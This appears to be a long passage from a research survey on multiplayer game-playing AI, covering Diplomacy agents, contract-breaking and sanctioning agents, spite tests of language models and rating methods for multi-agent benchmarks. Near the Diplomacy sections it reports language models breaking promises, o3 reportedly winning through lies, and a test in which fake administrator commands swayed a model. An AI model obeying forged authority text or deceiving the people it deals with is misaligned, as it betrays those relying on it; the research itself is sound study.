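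For example, suppose people choose move A 80 per cent of the time and move B 20 per cent, but B has an expected score of 0.4 and A only 0.3. If λ is 1, the agent chooses B about 22 per cent of the time, close to the human rate. If λ is 0.1, it chooses B 40 per cent of the time, and if λ is 0.01, it almost always does. But if people never chose B, the agent wouldn't either, however high its expected score.

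Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a range of values and described each value as a type of player, in Harsanyi's sense. High-λ types play much as people do, and low-λ types concentrate on their score. The agent plans as though the other players could be any of these types, but plays as a low-λ type itself.

Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. Both versions had a higher average score than any human who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third in a ratings model. Together with DORA's results, this is strong evidence that an agent needs to know its partners' conventions as well as how to play.

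This approach could also help with spoilers. If losing players often take revenge, the imitation network can learn to predict it without anyone explaining why they do it, whereas an analyst drawing up a list of types would have to think of revenge first. But the network can learn only from its inputs. DORA's networks received the current board, the previous board and the most recent orders as input, so an imitation network with the same inputs couldn't tell who had betrayed whom five years earlier in the game. The tournament's anonymity also stopped players from carrying grudges between games. Bakhtin and colleagues give no count of thrown games.

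Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, combined similar planning with a language model to play the standard game and negotiate in English. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played several games.

### Agents that break contracts

A shared convention helps players coordinate, but it doesn't stop them from breaking promises when it benefits them. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*. They took agents that had been trained to imitate human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, and let any two of them make a contract about the next turn.

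In one version, the only possible contract was peace, which barred each side from attacking the other's units or centres or helping anyone else to do so. In the other, a contract specified every order both sides would give. To choose a contract, an agent simulated possible outcomes of various contracts and used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the contract with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no contract. A contract that gains each side 4 therefore beats one that gains one side 9 and the other 1, because 16 is more than 9.

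Agents that could negotiate binding contracts over exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate. With binding peace contracts, they won up to 1.56 times as often.

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A *conditional deviator* makes a contract, assumes its partner will keep it, and gives the orders that are then best for itself. These agents won two to three times as often as the honest ones.

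The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused to negotiate with a contract-breaker for the rest of the game, which greatly reduced its advantage and sometimes removed it. *Sanctioning agents* went further and tried to hurt it. Once agent *j* broke a contract with agent *i*, agent *i* stopped maximising its own chance of winning, *Vᵢ*, and maximised

*Vᵢ* − α*Vⱼ*

for the rest of the game, with α set to 1. This is the same kind of formula that Morgan and colleagues used for spiteful bidders, except that a broken contract switches it on and it applies only to the player responsible. When sanctioning agents outnumbered conditional deviators, the deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

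A conditional deviator breaks a contract for even a slight advantage, so it provokes punishment early. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a *learned deviator*, which keeps its contracts until it can gain enough by breaking one and the others are too weak to do much about it. They tried many settings for these two thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games with each against six sanctioning agents. The best settings gave these results:

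| | Peace contracts | Contracts for exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a break | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Extra wins compared with a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The advantage is tiny. In a seven-player game, winning 1.7 per cent more often than each opponent means winning about 14.5 per cent of games instead of 14.3. Punishment therefore limited cheating to a few decisive moments near the end of the game, but didn't remove the temptation. Kramár and colleagues note that people sometimes play this way too, saving one crucial betrayal for late in the game.

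### When costly harm keeps order

Agents willing to harm others at a loss to themselves can make a game less stable, but they don't always. Spite could ruin Alice's equilibrium in the hand-raising game and stop two bargainers from agreeing. The sanctioning agents, however, care as much about an offender's losses as about their own gains, and a group of them keeps a selfish agent honest almost all the time.

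This works because other players can avoid triggering the agents' spite. The contract states exactly which orders it allows, and everyone sees the orders, so everyone knows who broke it. McCarthy's revenge rule has no such clear trigger, so its users can end up arguing about who is to blame. The potential offender must also be able to learn. A conditional deviator keeps breaking contracts no matter how often the others punish it, so the punishment hurts both sides and deters nobody. The learned deviator was honest only because Kramár and colleagues had tuned it over many games against agents that punish.

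The peace is also fragile. An agent that punishes lowers its own chance of winning, while everyone who negotiates with the offender in later games benefits. Within a single game, the punisher gains nothing by continuing to punish, because the betrayal has already happened. Agents that learned from their own results could therefore stop punishing, and breaking contracts would then be advantageous again. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or tracking reputations, could make honesty more stable.

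*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes the sanctioning agent as "an opponent with a grudge", but its retaliation can also affect players other than its target. Suppose Ben, with 16 centres, breaks a contract with Cal, who has 1. With α at 1, Cal will give up his 0.2 points to reduce Ben's score by 46.9, and Ann wins the game although she had no part in the quarrel. A player with a single unit can therefore retaliate severely if someone else is one centre short of winning. The experiments don't measure this side effect, because Kramár and colleagues compared the average results of deviators and defenders and didn't report which defenders benefited.

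Harming another player at a loss to oneself can either hold an arrangement together or break it up. It helps hold the arrangement together when a clear offence triggers it, possible offenders know this in advance, and enough players are willing to accept the losses. An agent that harms others regardless of what they do gives them no reason to behave better.

### What people did to Cicero

Cicero's developers measured its success mainly by its results, while Wongkamjan and colleagues looked at how it cooperated. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew a program was playing. They marked each message they sent as true or a lie, and each one they received as believable or not. They also entered their planned moves before negotiating, so the researchers could see whether a conversation had changed those plans.

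Copies of Cicero held about 59 per cent of the seats and won 20 of the 24 games, or 83 per cent. Talking seems to have contributed little. In 180 separate games among seven copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added an average of only 0.2 centres, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. In the games with people, Cicero persuaded a person to change a planned move in 10.9 per cent of its attempts, compared with 21.1 per cent when people tried to persuade each other.

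People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked about 5.3 per cent of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), against 2.0 per cent of their messages to other people (45 messages). Wongkamjan and colleagues link this to a belief that Cicero doesn't hold grudges. If they are right, people didn't expect Cicero to punish betrayal, a weakness it shared with Kramár and colleagues' honest negotiators.

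The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The participants may have minded less about deceiving a machine. They also thought Cicero was lying in 14.4 per cent of its messages, twice the rate they suspected in other people, so they may have felt entitled to lie in return. Their suspicion seems to have been misplaced. By the researchers' automatic measure, Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76 per cent of its messages, while people broke them in 1.2 per cent of messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of those to one another.

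When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked that measure, only about half of the broken commitments it had flagged were real. Kramár and colleagues' agents could see exactly when a partner broke a contract, but promises in ordinary English are vague, and players often change their plans during a long conversation. An agent that punished every flagged breach might therefore start feuds with honest partners, who would then have less reason to stay honest.

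### Language models: loyalty, betrayal and bad orders

Cicero needed special training, but ordinary language models can now play Diplomacy from a written description of the board. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets them do this. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of orders. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, narrowly ahead of Kimi-K2. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

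To measure honesty, Duffy and colleagues used one language model to pick out promises and another to judge whether the next orders kept them. They did this for four models, with eight games each. Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 per cent of its promises, the highest rate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent, the lowest. The rates varied much more by the type of promise:

| Promise broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 |
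|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 23.2% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Defence | 18.9% | 28.7% | 34.1% | 49.3% |
| Joint attack | 59.8% | 78.1% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Support | 65.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues call these figures betrayal rates and suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Some of these betrayals were probably mistakes, though a mistake can still lose an ally a province. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but it has to write a correct order to keep a promise of support. In the main test, the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of models' orders, and the researchers say that support orders were often invalid. Their judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

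The study also has some indirect evidence of loyalty. Other players usually turn against a power as it grows, but they stayed on good terms with o3 even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that this held o3 back by making it reluctant to attack its friends. When they reran the test without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.65 when the models could talk. This result is consistent with promises restraining o3, but also with Kimi-K2 being better at negotiating than at playing without negotiation.

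Accounts of games between different language models give a different picture of o3. In a June 2025 article, Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the system's creator describes o3 scheming against other models, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. The launch post, Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, reports that o3 won through lies and betrayal and that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. A player that refuses to betray anyone has an idiosyncratic utility in the sense used here, and its loyalty could decide a game between two rivals. These are anecdotes, chosen because they were entertaining, but the study offers some support. Models generally came to regard the other powers as enemies as they gained centres, and Claude Opus 4 was the only exception.

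A model's consistent style may still depend on the prompt. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9 per cent of the time under a basic prompt, but only 24.1 per cent when the instructions insisted on attack. With the same aggressive prompt, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. A model that seems to prefer peace may simply not have been told how to win, and a user could as easily give it some other goal.

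Another player can also try to supply the goal. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which everyone treated Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win the others over in a single round of negotiation. One method was to send a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey. Fake commands improved relations in 31 per cent of attempts, compared with 11 per cent for lying. The result is for only one recipient, Mistral-Small, and the researchers measured how it described the relationship, not what it did next. But if a fake command can also change a model's orders, a player trying to reach 18 centres wouldn't need to earn the kingmaker's favour.

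None of these studies counted grudges or thrown games. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) scored language models on their results and their moves in games with two to five agents. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages from human games into eight tactics, such as building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing specific moves, at 0.24, and was 0.18 for apologies. An apology may prevent a grudge, but players in strong positions may also have more allies to talk to. Li and colleagues didn't track what betrayed players did afterwards.

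Duffy and colleagues have a tool that could test for grudges directly. It replays a single turn 30 to 120 times, using about an eightieth of the text that full games would need. Researchers could start from a position with 17, 16 and 1 centres and change only the history, so that the player with 16 has betrayed the smallest power in one version and kept every promise in the other. If the smallest power gave the leader the win more often after a betrayal, that would suggest a grudge. If it did so equally often in both versions, it might be indifferent or might not understand what its last unit could do.

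## How to score agents when opponents may not play to win

Replaying one turn could show how a model treats someone who has betrayed it, but developers usually want a broader score for comparing agents. In a two-player zero-sum game, a score can describe an agent on its own, but with three or more players, it also depends on the agent's *background population*, the set of other agents it meets. One spoiler in that population can change the score a great deal.

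### What exploitability leaves out

In two-player zero-sum games, researchers often measure a strategy by its *exploitability*, which is the value of the game minus the strategy's lowest expected payoff against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture has an exploitability of 0 and always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1. The measure is incomplete even in these games, because a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns (*Search in Imperfect Information Games*).

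With more players, there is generally no single value to subtract from. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, uses the usual extension. For a list of strategies *s*, exploitability is the largest value of

*pᵢ(s; rᵢ)* − *pᵢ(s)*

over all players *i* and all strategies *rᵢ*. This is the most that any player could gain by switching alone, so it is 0 exactly when *s* is a Nash equilibrium.

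The extended measure scores all the players' strategies together, and it counts what a player gains by deviating, not what the others lose. Alice's pure equilibrium in the hand-raising game therefore has an exploitability of 0, although Bob can take the win from her without lowering his own payoff. An exact equilibrium of three-player Kuhn poker also has an exploitability of 0, although player 2 can triple player 1's loss without lowering its own payoff. In a five-card version of the game, Ganzfried's algorithm reached an exploitability of 0.0016. No player could gain more than that by switching strategies, but this doesn't limit how much one player could make another lose.

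MacQueen and Wright's vulnerability measure counts harm, but it assumes that all the other players may act together. In Diplomacy, where that would pit six powers against one, almost any strategy would score badly. Researchers therefore use practical tests. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) tested SearchBot by training an agent to beat six copies of it and by having expert humans play repeatedly against six copies. Both tests measure whether a lone opponent can profit, so they could miss one who only wants to do damage.

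### A 241-point gap between equals

Most published scores are ratings that summarise results against other agents. The best-known system, Elo, comes from chess. It gives each player a rating *r* and predicts that A will beat B with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*r*_B − *r*_A)/400)).

Evaluators usually apply Elo to games with more than two players by breaking each game into pairs of players and counting the higher finisher in each pair as the winner. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, turned each seven-player Diplomacy game into 21 pairwise results.

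Suppose A and B are equally strong and play many games with C, which can never win but always decides whether A or B does. C chooses A in 80 per cent of games, perhaps because the same company built A and C. A then finishes ahead of B 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.8/0.2), or about 241 points. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a November 2026 leaderboard of 39 language models, on which the same gap separates the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 21st place.

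Playing more games doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 241 more precise. Rotating the seats doesn't help either, since C's preference applies to A in any seat. Hiding the players' names helps only if C can't recognise A from its play.

The gap is smaller if C is present in only some of the games:

| Share of A and B's games that include C | Games in which A finishes ahead | Elo gap |
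|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 241 |
| Half | 65% | 108 |
| One in ten | 53% | 21 |
| None | 50% | 0 |

Even a 21-point difference can matter, because neighbouring models in the middle of Plomecka and colleagues' leaderboard are at most 9 points apart. An evaluator would need more than 1,000 games to distinguish a 53 per cent record from an even one with 95 per cent confidence.

C's support might reflect A's skill if A earned it by keeping promises or negotiating well. In Diplomacy, winning over a kingmaker is part of the game. But A's rating is the same whether A earned the support or C would have given it anyway. To tell which happened, an evaluator has to change the third player or A's behaviour and see whether A's advantage remains.

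### Elo, TrueSkill and copies

TrueSkill, a related system, estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. It handles games with several players and agents that have played different numbers of games. Its uncertainty reflects limited data, not C's favouritism, so TrueSkill becomes more confident that A is better as results accumulate.

Adding copies of the spoiler distorts the ratings further. Suppose C and seven ordinary agents take turns as the third player, so that C appears in one of every eight games between A and B. The Elo gap between A and B is about 26 points. If someone enters eight more copies of C, one of the nine appears in more than half of these games, and the gap rises to about 122 even though neither A nor B has changed.

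In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues had already shown that copies can distort Elo in two-player games, since an agent's rating rises if the pool contains many copies of an opponent it beats. They proposed *Nash averaging*, in which two imaginary players each pick an agent from the table of results and want their own agent to win. An agent's rating is its expected result against the equilibrium mixture of picks. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads its choices most evenly. Copies share the weight of the original, so adding them does not change the ratings.

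That protection doesn't extend to C. Nash averaging needs a two-player zero-sum table, so an evaluator must first average over the third players. The resulting table already includes A's advantage over B, so Nash averaging gives A all the weight. Extra copies of C still increase that advantage unless the evaluator fixes how often each third player appears.

### Ratings that use the whole line-up

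Some methods keep the full line-up of each game. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats each seat as a player who picks an agent. It finds a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a set of probabilities for the possible line-ups under which no seat would gain on average by committing in advance to one agent. An agent's rating is the average change in a seat's payoff from always picking that agent, so it is never above 0. Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the ratings, and Marris and colleagues describe the method as the first with this property for any number of players and any payoffs.

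In the example, suppose a win is worth 1 and that A and B do equally well in every line-up without C. A seat that always picks A wins at least a third of the time, and more if another seat picks C. The three seats' chances of winning add up to 1, so in equilibrium each wins exactly a third of the time, which is possible only if no seat picks C. C therefore has a rating of −⅓, and A and B both have a rating of 0, which removes the 241-point gap between them.

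*α-Rank* (2019) also puts A and B level. This method imagines a population of agents for each seat. From time to time a different agent appears in one population and either dies out or takes over, and the ratings depend on how long each line-up lasts. According to *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), the probability of a takeover is

(1 − e^(−αΔ))/(1 − e^(−α*m*Δ)),

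where Δ is the change in the seat's payoff, *m* is the population size and α is the strength of selection. When α is large, a switch that raises the payoff almost always takes over and one that lowers it almost never does. C therefore dies out.

If a switch makes no difference to the payoff, its chance of taking over a population of size *m* is 1/*m*. α-rank can therefore detect that an equilibrium depends on an indifferent player. In the hand-raising game, Bob sometimes drifts into lowering his hand. With populations of 50 and very strong selection, the process spends about four-fifths of its time at Alice's pure equilibrium. But this drift is random, so it can't represent a Bob who wants Alice to lose, let alone one who would accept a lower payoff to make that happen.

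Both methods remove C from the calculation because C never wins. Removing C is useful for comparing the skill of A and B, but misleading for anyone who expects to play against C. A spoiler that won its fair share of games would remain in the calculation. The methods also need far more data than pairwise ratings. Thirty-nine models form 741 pairs, but 9,139 groups of three and more than 15 million groups of seven. Lanctot and colleagues calculated that a full table for a set of human Diplomacy games with 52,958 players would need about 10³² entries.

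### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Voting theory can rank agents from incomplete results by treating each game as a ballot that ranks its players, then combining the ballots with a voting rule. An agent that finishes ahead of each rival in most of their games together is a *Condorcet winner*. The Kemeny-Young rule chooses the overall ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, but finding that ranking soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, since even 16 agents have about 21 trillion possible rankings.

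Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate this rule by giving each agent a rating θ, usually between 0 and 100. Whenever *a* finishes ahead of *b*, the method adds a penalty of

1/(1 + e^((θₐ − θ_b)/τ)),

where τ controls how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 if *a* has a much higher rating than *b*, and close to 1 if *a* has a much lower one. The computer starts with equal ratings and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the total penalty.

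Elo uses the same curve as Soft Condorcet Optimization but penalises errors by their logarithm, so one surprising result can carry a very large penalty. In Soft Condorcet Optimization, a single result can never add more than 1 to the total penalty, which limits the influence of occasional spoiling. Suppose X, Y and Z play five games. Three finish in the order X, Y, Z. In the other two, someone spoils X's game and the order is Y, Z, X. Elo puts Y first because Y wins seven of the 15 pairwise comparisons and X wins only six. But X finished ahead of each rival in three of the five games. Soft Condorcet Optimization puts X first because the ranking X, Y, Z disagrees with four of the pairwise results, while Y, X, Z disagrees with five.

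This method doesn't help when the spoiler affects most games. If C favours A in 80 per cent of games, A is a Condorcet winner. Lanctot and colleagues prove that the best solution gives a Condorcet winner the highest rating allowed, so A would get 100. A would also get 100 if C favoured it in only 51 per cent of games, whereas the Elo gap would shrink to 7 points.

Lanctot and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data, including PrefLib, an archive of real rankings from elections, sports and other sources. In 865 PrefLib cases with at most ten options, where they could compute the Kemeny-Young ranking exactly, the method disagreed with it on at most 4.3 per cent of pairs on average. They also simulated four-player contests among 20 agents of known skill. When at least 59 per cent of the pairs had never met, the method recovered the true order better than Elo and the other voting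 rules did.

The third test used 31,049 Diplomacy games that people played online between 2008 and 2019. Lanctot and colleagues fitted the ratings to 28,049 games and predicted the order of finish in the other 3,000, repeating this with 50 random splits. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so guessing would put 10.5 pairs in the wrong order on average.

| Method | Pairs in the wrong order per game |
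|---|---|
| Soft Condorcet Optimization, Fenchel-Young version | 8.05 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization, version described above | 8.10 |
| Elo | 8.34 |
| Copeland, the best of the other voting rules | 8.34 |

The improvement is small, from about 60 to 62 per cent of pairs in the right order. This may slightly overstate the gain, because the table reports the lowest errors, and errors rose again with further training. The Fenchel-Young version, which predicted best, uses a different penalty that accounts for how many places apart two players finish. It doesn't always put a Condorcet winner first, and like Elo, it would put Y ahead of X.

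*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates AI systems by ranking programs within each game with α-rank, then combining the rankings across games with Soft Condorcet Optimization. Neither step shows why a program lost. Likewise, the Diplomacy data don't distinguish a player who threw away a position out of spite from one who played badly.

### Changing who sits at the table

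A rating method can't identify a spoiler from the results alone, so evaluators have to vary the population. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of more than 80 tests that does this systematically. Developers can train agents in each game, but the agents meet the test's background population only when the test begins. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, which Leibo and colleagues write as a function of the background population.

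In *visitor* mode, the agents under test are a minority among unfamiliar agents, and in *resident* mode they are the majority. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the situation of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or common on the road. Another mode fills every seat with copies of one agent to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

Visitor mode shows whether an agent can fit in with other agents' conventions, which the lone DORA among SearchBots failed to do. Resident mode is better for finding spoilers because it shows how much damage one outsider can do to an established group. Evaluators using this mode should record what the residents lose as well as what the outsider gains. Leibo and colleagues also suggest measuring the background players' reward, which would reveal whether the agents under test are themselves the spoilers.

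They found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped less well with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own. An agent's performance among cooperative copies of itself may therefore be a poor guide to its performance among a mix of other agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also focused on unfamiliar partners, and Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in language-model agents in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

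Scripted players give the evaluator more control because their goals are known. Abou Risk and Szafron's card-blind poker programs showed how much scripted players can reveal. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) uses a design that would work well for testing kingmakers. Its main test has 480 three-player matches among 12 language-model players in ten board games. In three further sets of 60 matches, a scripted player joins two language models. One script moves at random, one follows simple rules and one searches ahead. The three sets use the same games, starting positions, opponents and seats, so only the scripted player changes.

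The researchers used these matches to estimate how strong the scripts were. The same design could show how a third player affects the balance between the other two. In the example of A and B, an evaluator could write one script that favours A in 80 per cent of games and another that favours B equally often. A would win 80 per cent of games with the first and 20 per cent with the second. These results give two measures that a single rating would combine. The average, 50 per cent, correctly shows that A and B are equally strong. The difference, 60 percentage points, shows how much a kingmaker can sway their games.

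### What multiplayer arenas measure

Public arenas rate language models in games with more than two players. *LLMsPark* (2025) uses Elo for a benchmark that includes a six-player spy-finding game. *SocialGym* (2026) has 22 games and states that a model's score depends on whom it plays. Each model plays every role against agents running the other models, and the schedule balances the opponents. This balancing prevents one model from meeting more weak opponents or spoilers than another, but it can't correct for a spoiler that treats two models differently.

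*MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a 2025 competition with 944 submitted agents and 29,571 games, provides the clearest evidence that other players' behaviour can distort a ranking. In Secret Mafia, a six-player game of hidden roles, at least one player made an invalid move in half of the final-stage games. The top agent in the division for small models made such errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made them in 129. In 61 games, an opponent's error led to a forfeit. The organisers concluded that the rankings largely rewarded surviving other agents' mistakes.

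An agent that ruins a game by mistake is still a spoiler under the definition used here. The organisers suggest that if more than about 30 per cent of games contain errors, and games that end early typically last less than half the expected length, a high rank reflects skill at coping with faulty opponents more than strategy. They also found that Secret Mafia rankings differed between the divisions for small and unrestricted models, partly because the divisions used different matchmaking. This comparison is weaker evidence because the entrants differed too.

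The competition's three-player prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, and the organisers considered its rankings much easier to interpret. But its rules make kingmaking easy. Each player decides separately whether to cooperate with each opponent, and only the highest total score wins. A player too far behind to win can therefore cooperate with one leader and defect against the other in the last round, which may decide who wins. Kingmaking doesn't show up in the error counts, and the arena would record the result as a difference in skill.

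Plomecka and colleagues' leaderboard covers 147,015 two-sided games, each between two players or two teams, with one model running each team. After 16 new models joined, the 15 original models that hadn't changed moved by at most one place relative to one another. This suggests that rankings can be very stable when no third party can interfere. Plomecka and colleagues still describe their ratings as conditional on the pool of models, and they leave games with more than two sides for future work.

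### Would adding spoilers make a test arbitrary?

An evaluator who wants to include spoilers has no obvious way to choose which ones. The spoiler, C, might favour A, attack whoever is ahead, punish the last player to attack it, or follow a user's instruction to finish second. The choice can determine the result. With one version of C, A leads B by 241 points, and swapping how C treats A and B gives B the same lead. A developer could argue for the version that suits its own model, or train the model to handle only the spoilers in the test.

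But a test without spoilers also reflects a choice that everyone should be trying to win. Pluribus's organisers paid the professional players in a way that encouraged this. *MINDGAMES* provides a fixed set of opponents for rating future agents, chosen for high ratings and low error rates. This makes results easier to compare and removes most accidental spoilers, but a high score against these opponents is no evidence that an agent can cope with unreliable ones.

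No population is neutral, but some are easier to defend than others. To find out which agent is best at winning among players who want to win, the evaluator should leave out spoilers, which only add noise, and check that the remaining players really are trying to win. To predict results in a mixed group, the evaluator can base the scripts on behaviour seen in real games, choose them before testing begins, and include a mirrored version of any script that favours a particular player. Separate scores for each population are more informative than one average, because readers can give more weight to the population they expect to meet.

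An evaluator can also train an agent whose only reward is the loss of the agent under test, which removes the need to list possible opponents. This estimates the most damage one player can do, whatever its motive, though that may be far more than is likely to happen. A small set of scripts may come reasonably close to the same estimate. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the most damaging program in a fixed set did about 75 per cent as much damage, on average, as an opponent trained for the purpose. But rock-paper-scissors has only two players, and with three, a test that uses programs written to win could miss much of the damage a spoiler can do.

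## Spoilers among deployed AI agents

A company can't control which other agents its AI agent will meet in deployment, whereas an evaluator can choose which spoilers to include in a test. The agents it meets in deployment may belong to strangers, run on different models and follow instructions that nobody else can see.

### Where odd goals could come from

The simplest source of spoiler behavior is the user. A firm may tell its buying agent never to deal with a certain supplier, without saying why. Instructions can also have effects that the user didn't intend. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulated society in which some agents had instructions to put their own survival and reproduction first. They had no instructions to attack one another, but one agent decided that another of its own type was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it, cutting its health from 20 points to 14.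 The victim never fought back, and a coalition of other agents later eliminated the attacker. This is a single case, and it looks more like misjudged self-interest than spite because the attacker expected to gain.

An agent's goal can also depend on which model it runs on. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B put themselves first by default, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's models pursued the common good even at their own expense. Training may explain some of these differences. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason become free-riders in public goods games, in which players contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. A free-rider isn't a spoiler, because it gains from its conduct, but it may become one when its payoff no longer depends on what it does.

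An agent can become a kingmaker partway through a task. Suppose Cal's agent can no longer earn its fee because it missed a deadline, or can't win any more contracts because it has spent its budget. If its vote still decides whether Ann's or Ben's proposal goes ahead, it is a kingmaker, although nobody gave it an unusual goal. An agent can also do the same damage through a plain fault, such as misreading a message.

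### Why a user might misstate the goal

Users can also gain by giving their own agents a false goal. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each enter a few figures into a learning agent, which then plays a repeated game for them. Each agent minimises regret and receives only its own user's figures. The users are therefore playing a second game, in which each chooses what figures to enter.

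In one example, Ann and Ben own firms that make the same product. Their agents choose quantities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and the market price is 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂). Each unit costs 1/2 to make. Over time, the agents' average play approaches the Nash equilibrium for the costs their users entered. If both users enter their true costs, each firm makes 1/6 of a unit, the price is 2/3, and each firm earns a profit of (2/3 − 1/2) × 1/6 = 1/36.

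Suppose Ann enters a cost of *x* while Ben enters the true cost. In the new equilibrium, Ann's firm produces (1.5 − 2*x*)/3 and Ben's produces *x*/3. The price is *x*/3 above the true cost, so Ann's real profit is *x*(1.5 − 2*x*)/9, which is highest when *x* is 3/8. At that value, her agent produces more because it treats production as cheaper than it is, and Ben's agent cuts back. Ann's extra sales more than make up for the lower price.

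| | Cost Ann enters | Cost Ben enters | Price | Ann's profit (thousandths) | Ben's profit (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | ½ | ½ | 0.667 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Only Ann misreports | 3/8 | ½ | 0.625 | 31.3 | 15.6 |
| Both misreport | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0.600 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The last row is the equilibrium of the users' game. Each user has a reason to misreport, but both end up worse off than if they had been honest, and only their customers benefit.

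Ann only wants money, and she gains, so she isn't a spoiler in the sense used here. But her agent produces exactly as much as an agent would if it knew the true cost and disliked Ben's profit as much as it valued its own (α = 1). Anyone who knew this cost might therefore think Ann's agent was spiteful. Other agents can't tell from its output whether it is.

Kolumbus and Nisan analyse only two-player games. If we add a third identical firm and assume that the agents still settle into equilibrium, Ann does best by entering a cost of 1/3. Her profit rises by a third, from 1/64 to 1/48, while the other two firms' profits each fall by more than half, from 1/64 to 1/144.

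False goals don't always do harm. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, both users do better by misreporting than by being honest. In games similar to matching pennies, each user can gain by misreporting if the other is honest, but in the equilibrium of the users' game, they get the same payoffs as if both were honest. All these results are for agents that follow a regret-minimising rule, which language-model agents may not do.

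### Measuring spite in language models

A simple way to test for spite is to let a model give up points to hurt another. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, offered eight models choices like the ones below. If a model's utility is its own points minus α times the other's, its best choice depends on α as follows:

| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Best choice when α is |
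|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

Each model made a choice, was told whether it was ahead or behind, and could change its choice. It was then shown what the other model had supposedly picked and could change again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing option B. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that lost the other model many points, even when it lost points too. In a different version of the test, Qwen3-30B gave up four points to lower the score of an opponent that had played aggressively.

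Choosing B is weak evidence of spite, because a model playing only to finish ahead would also prefer it to A. The most revealing condition is when the model is so far behind that no available choice would let it catch up. Playing to win can't explain why a model would give up points to harm another player there, though it may still be trying to narrow the gap. The study's summary scores are also easy to misread, since one labelled "self-first" rises as a model gives up more of its own points.

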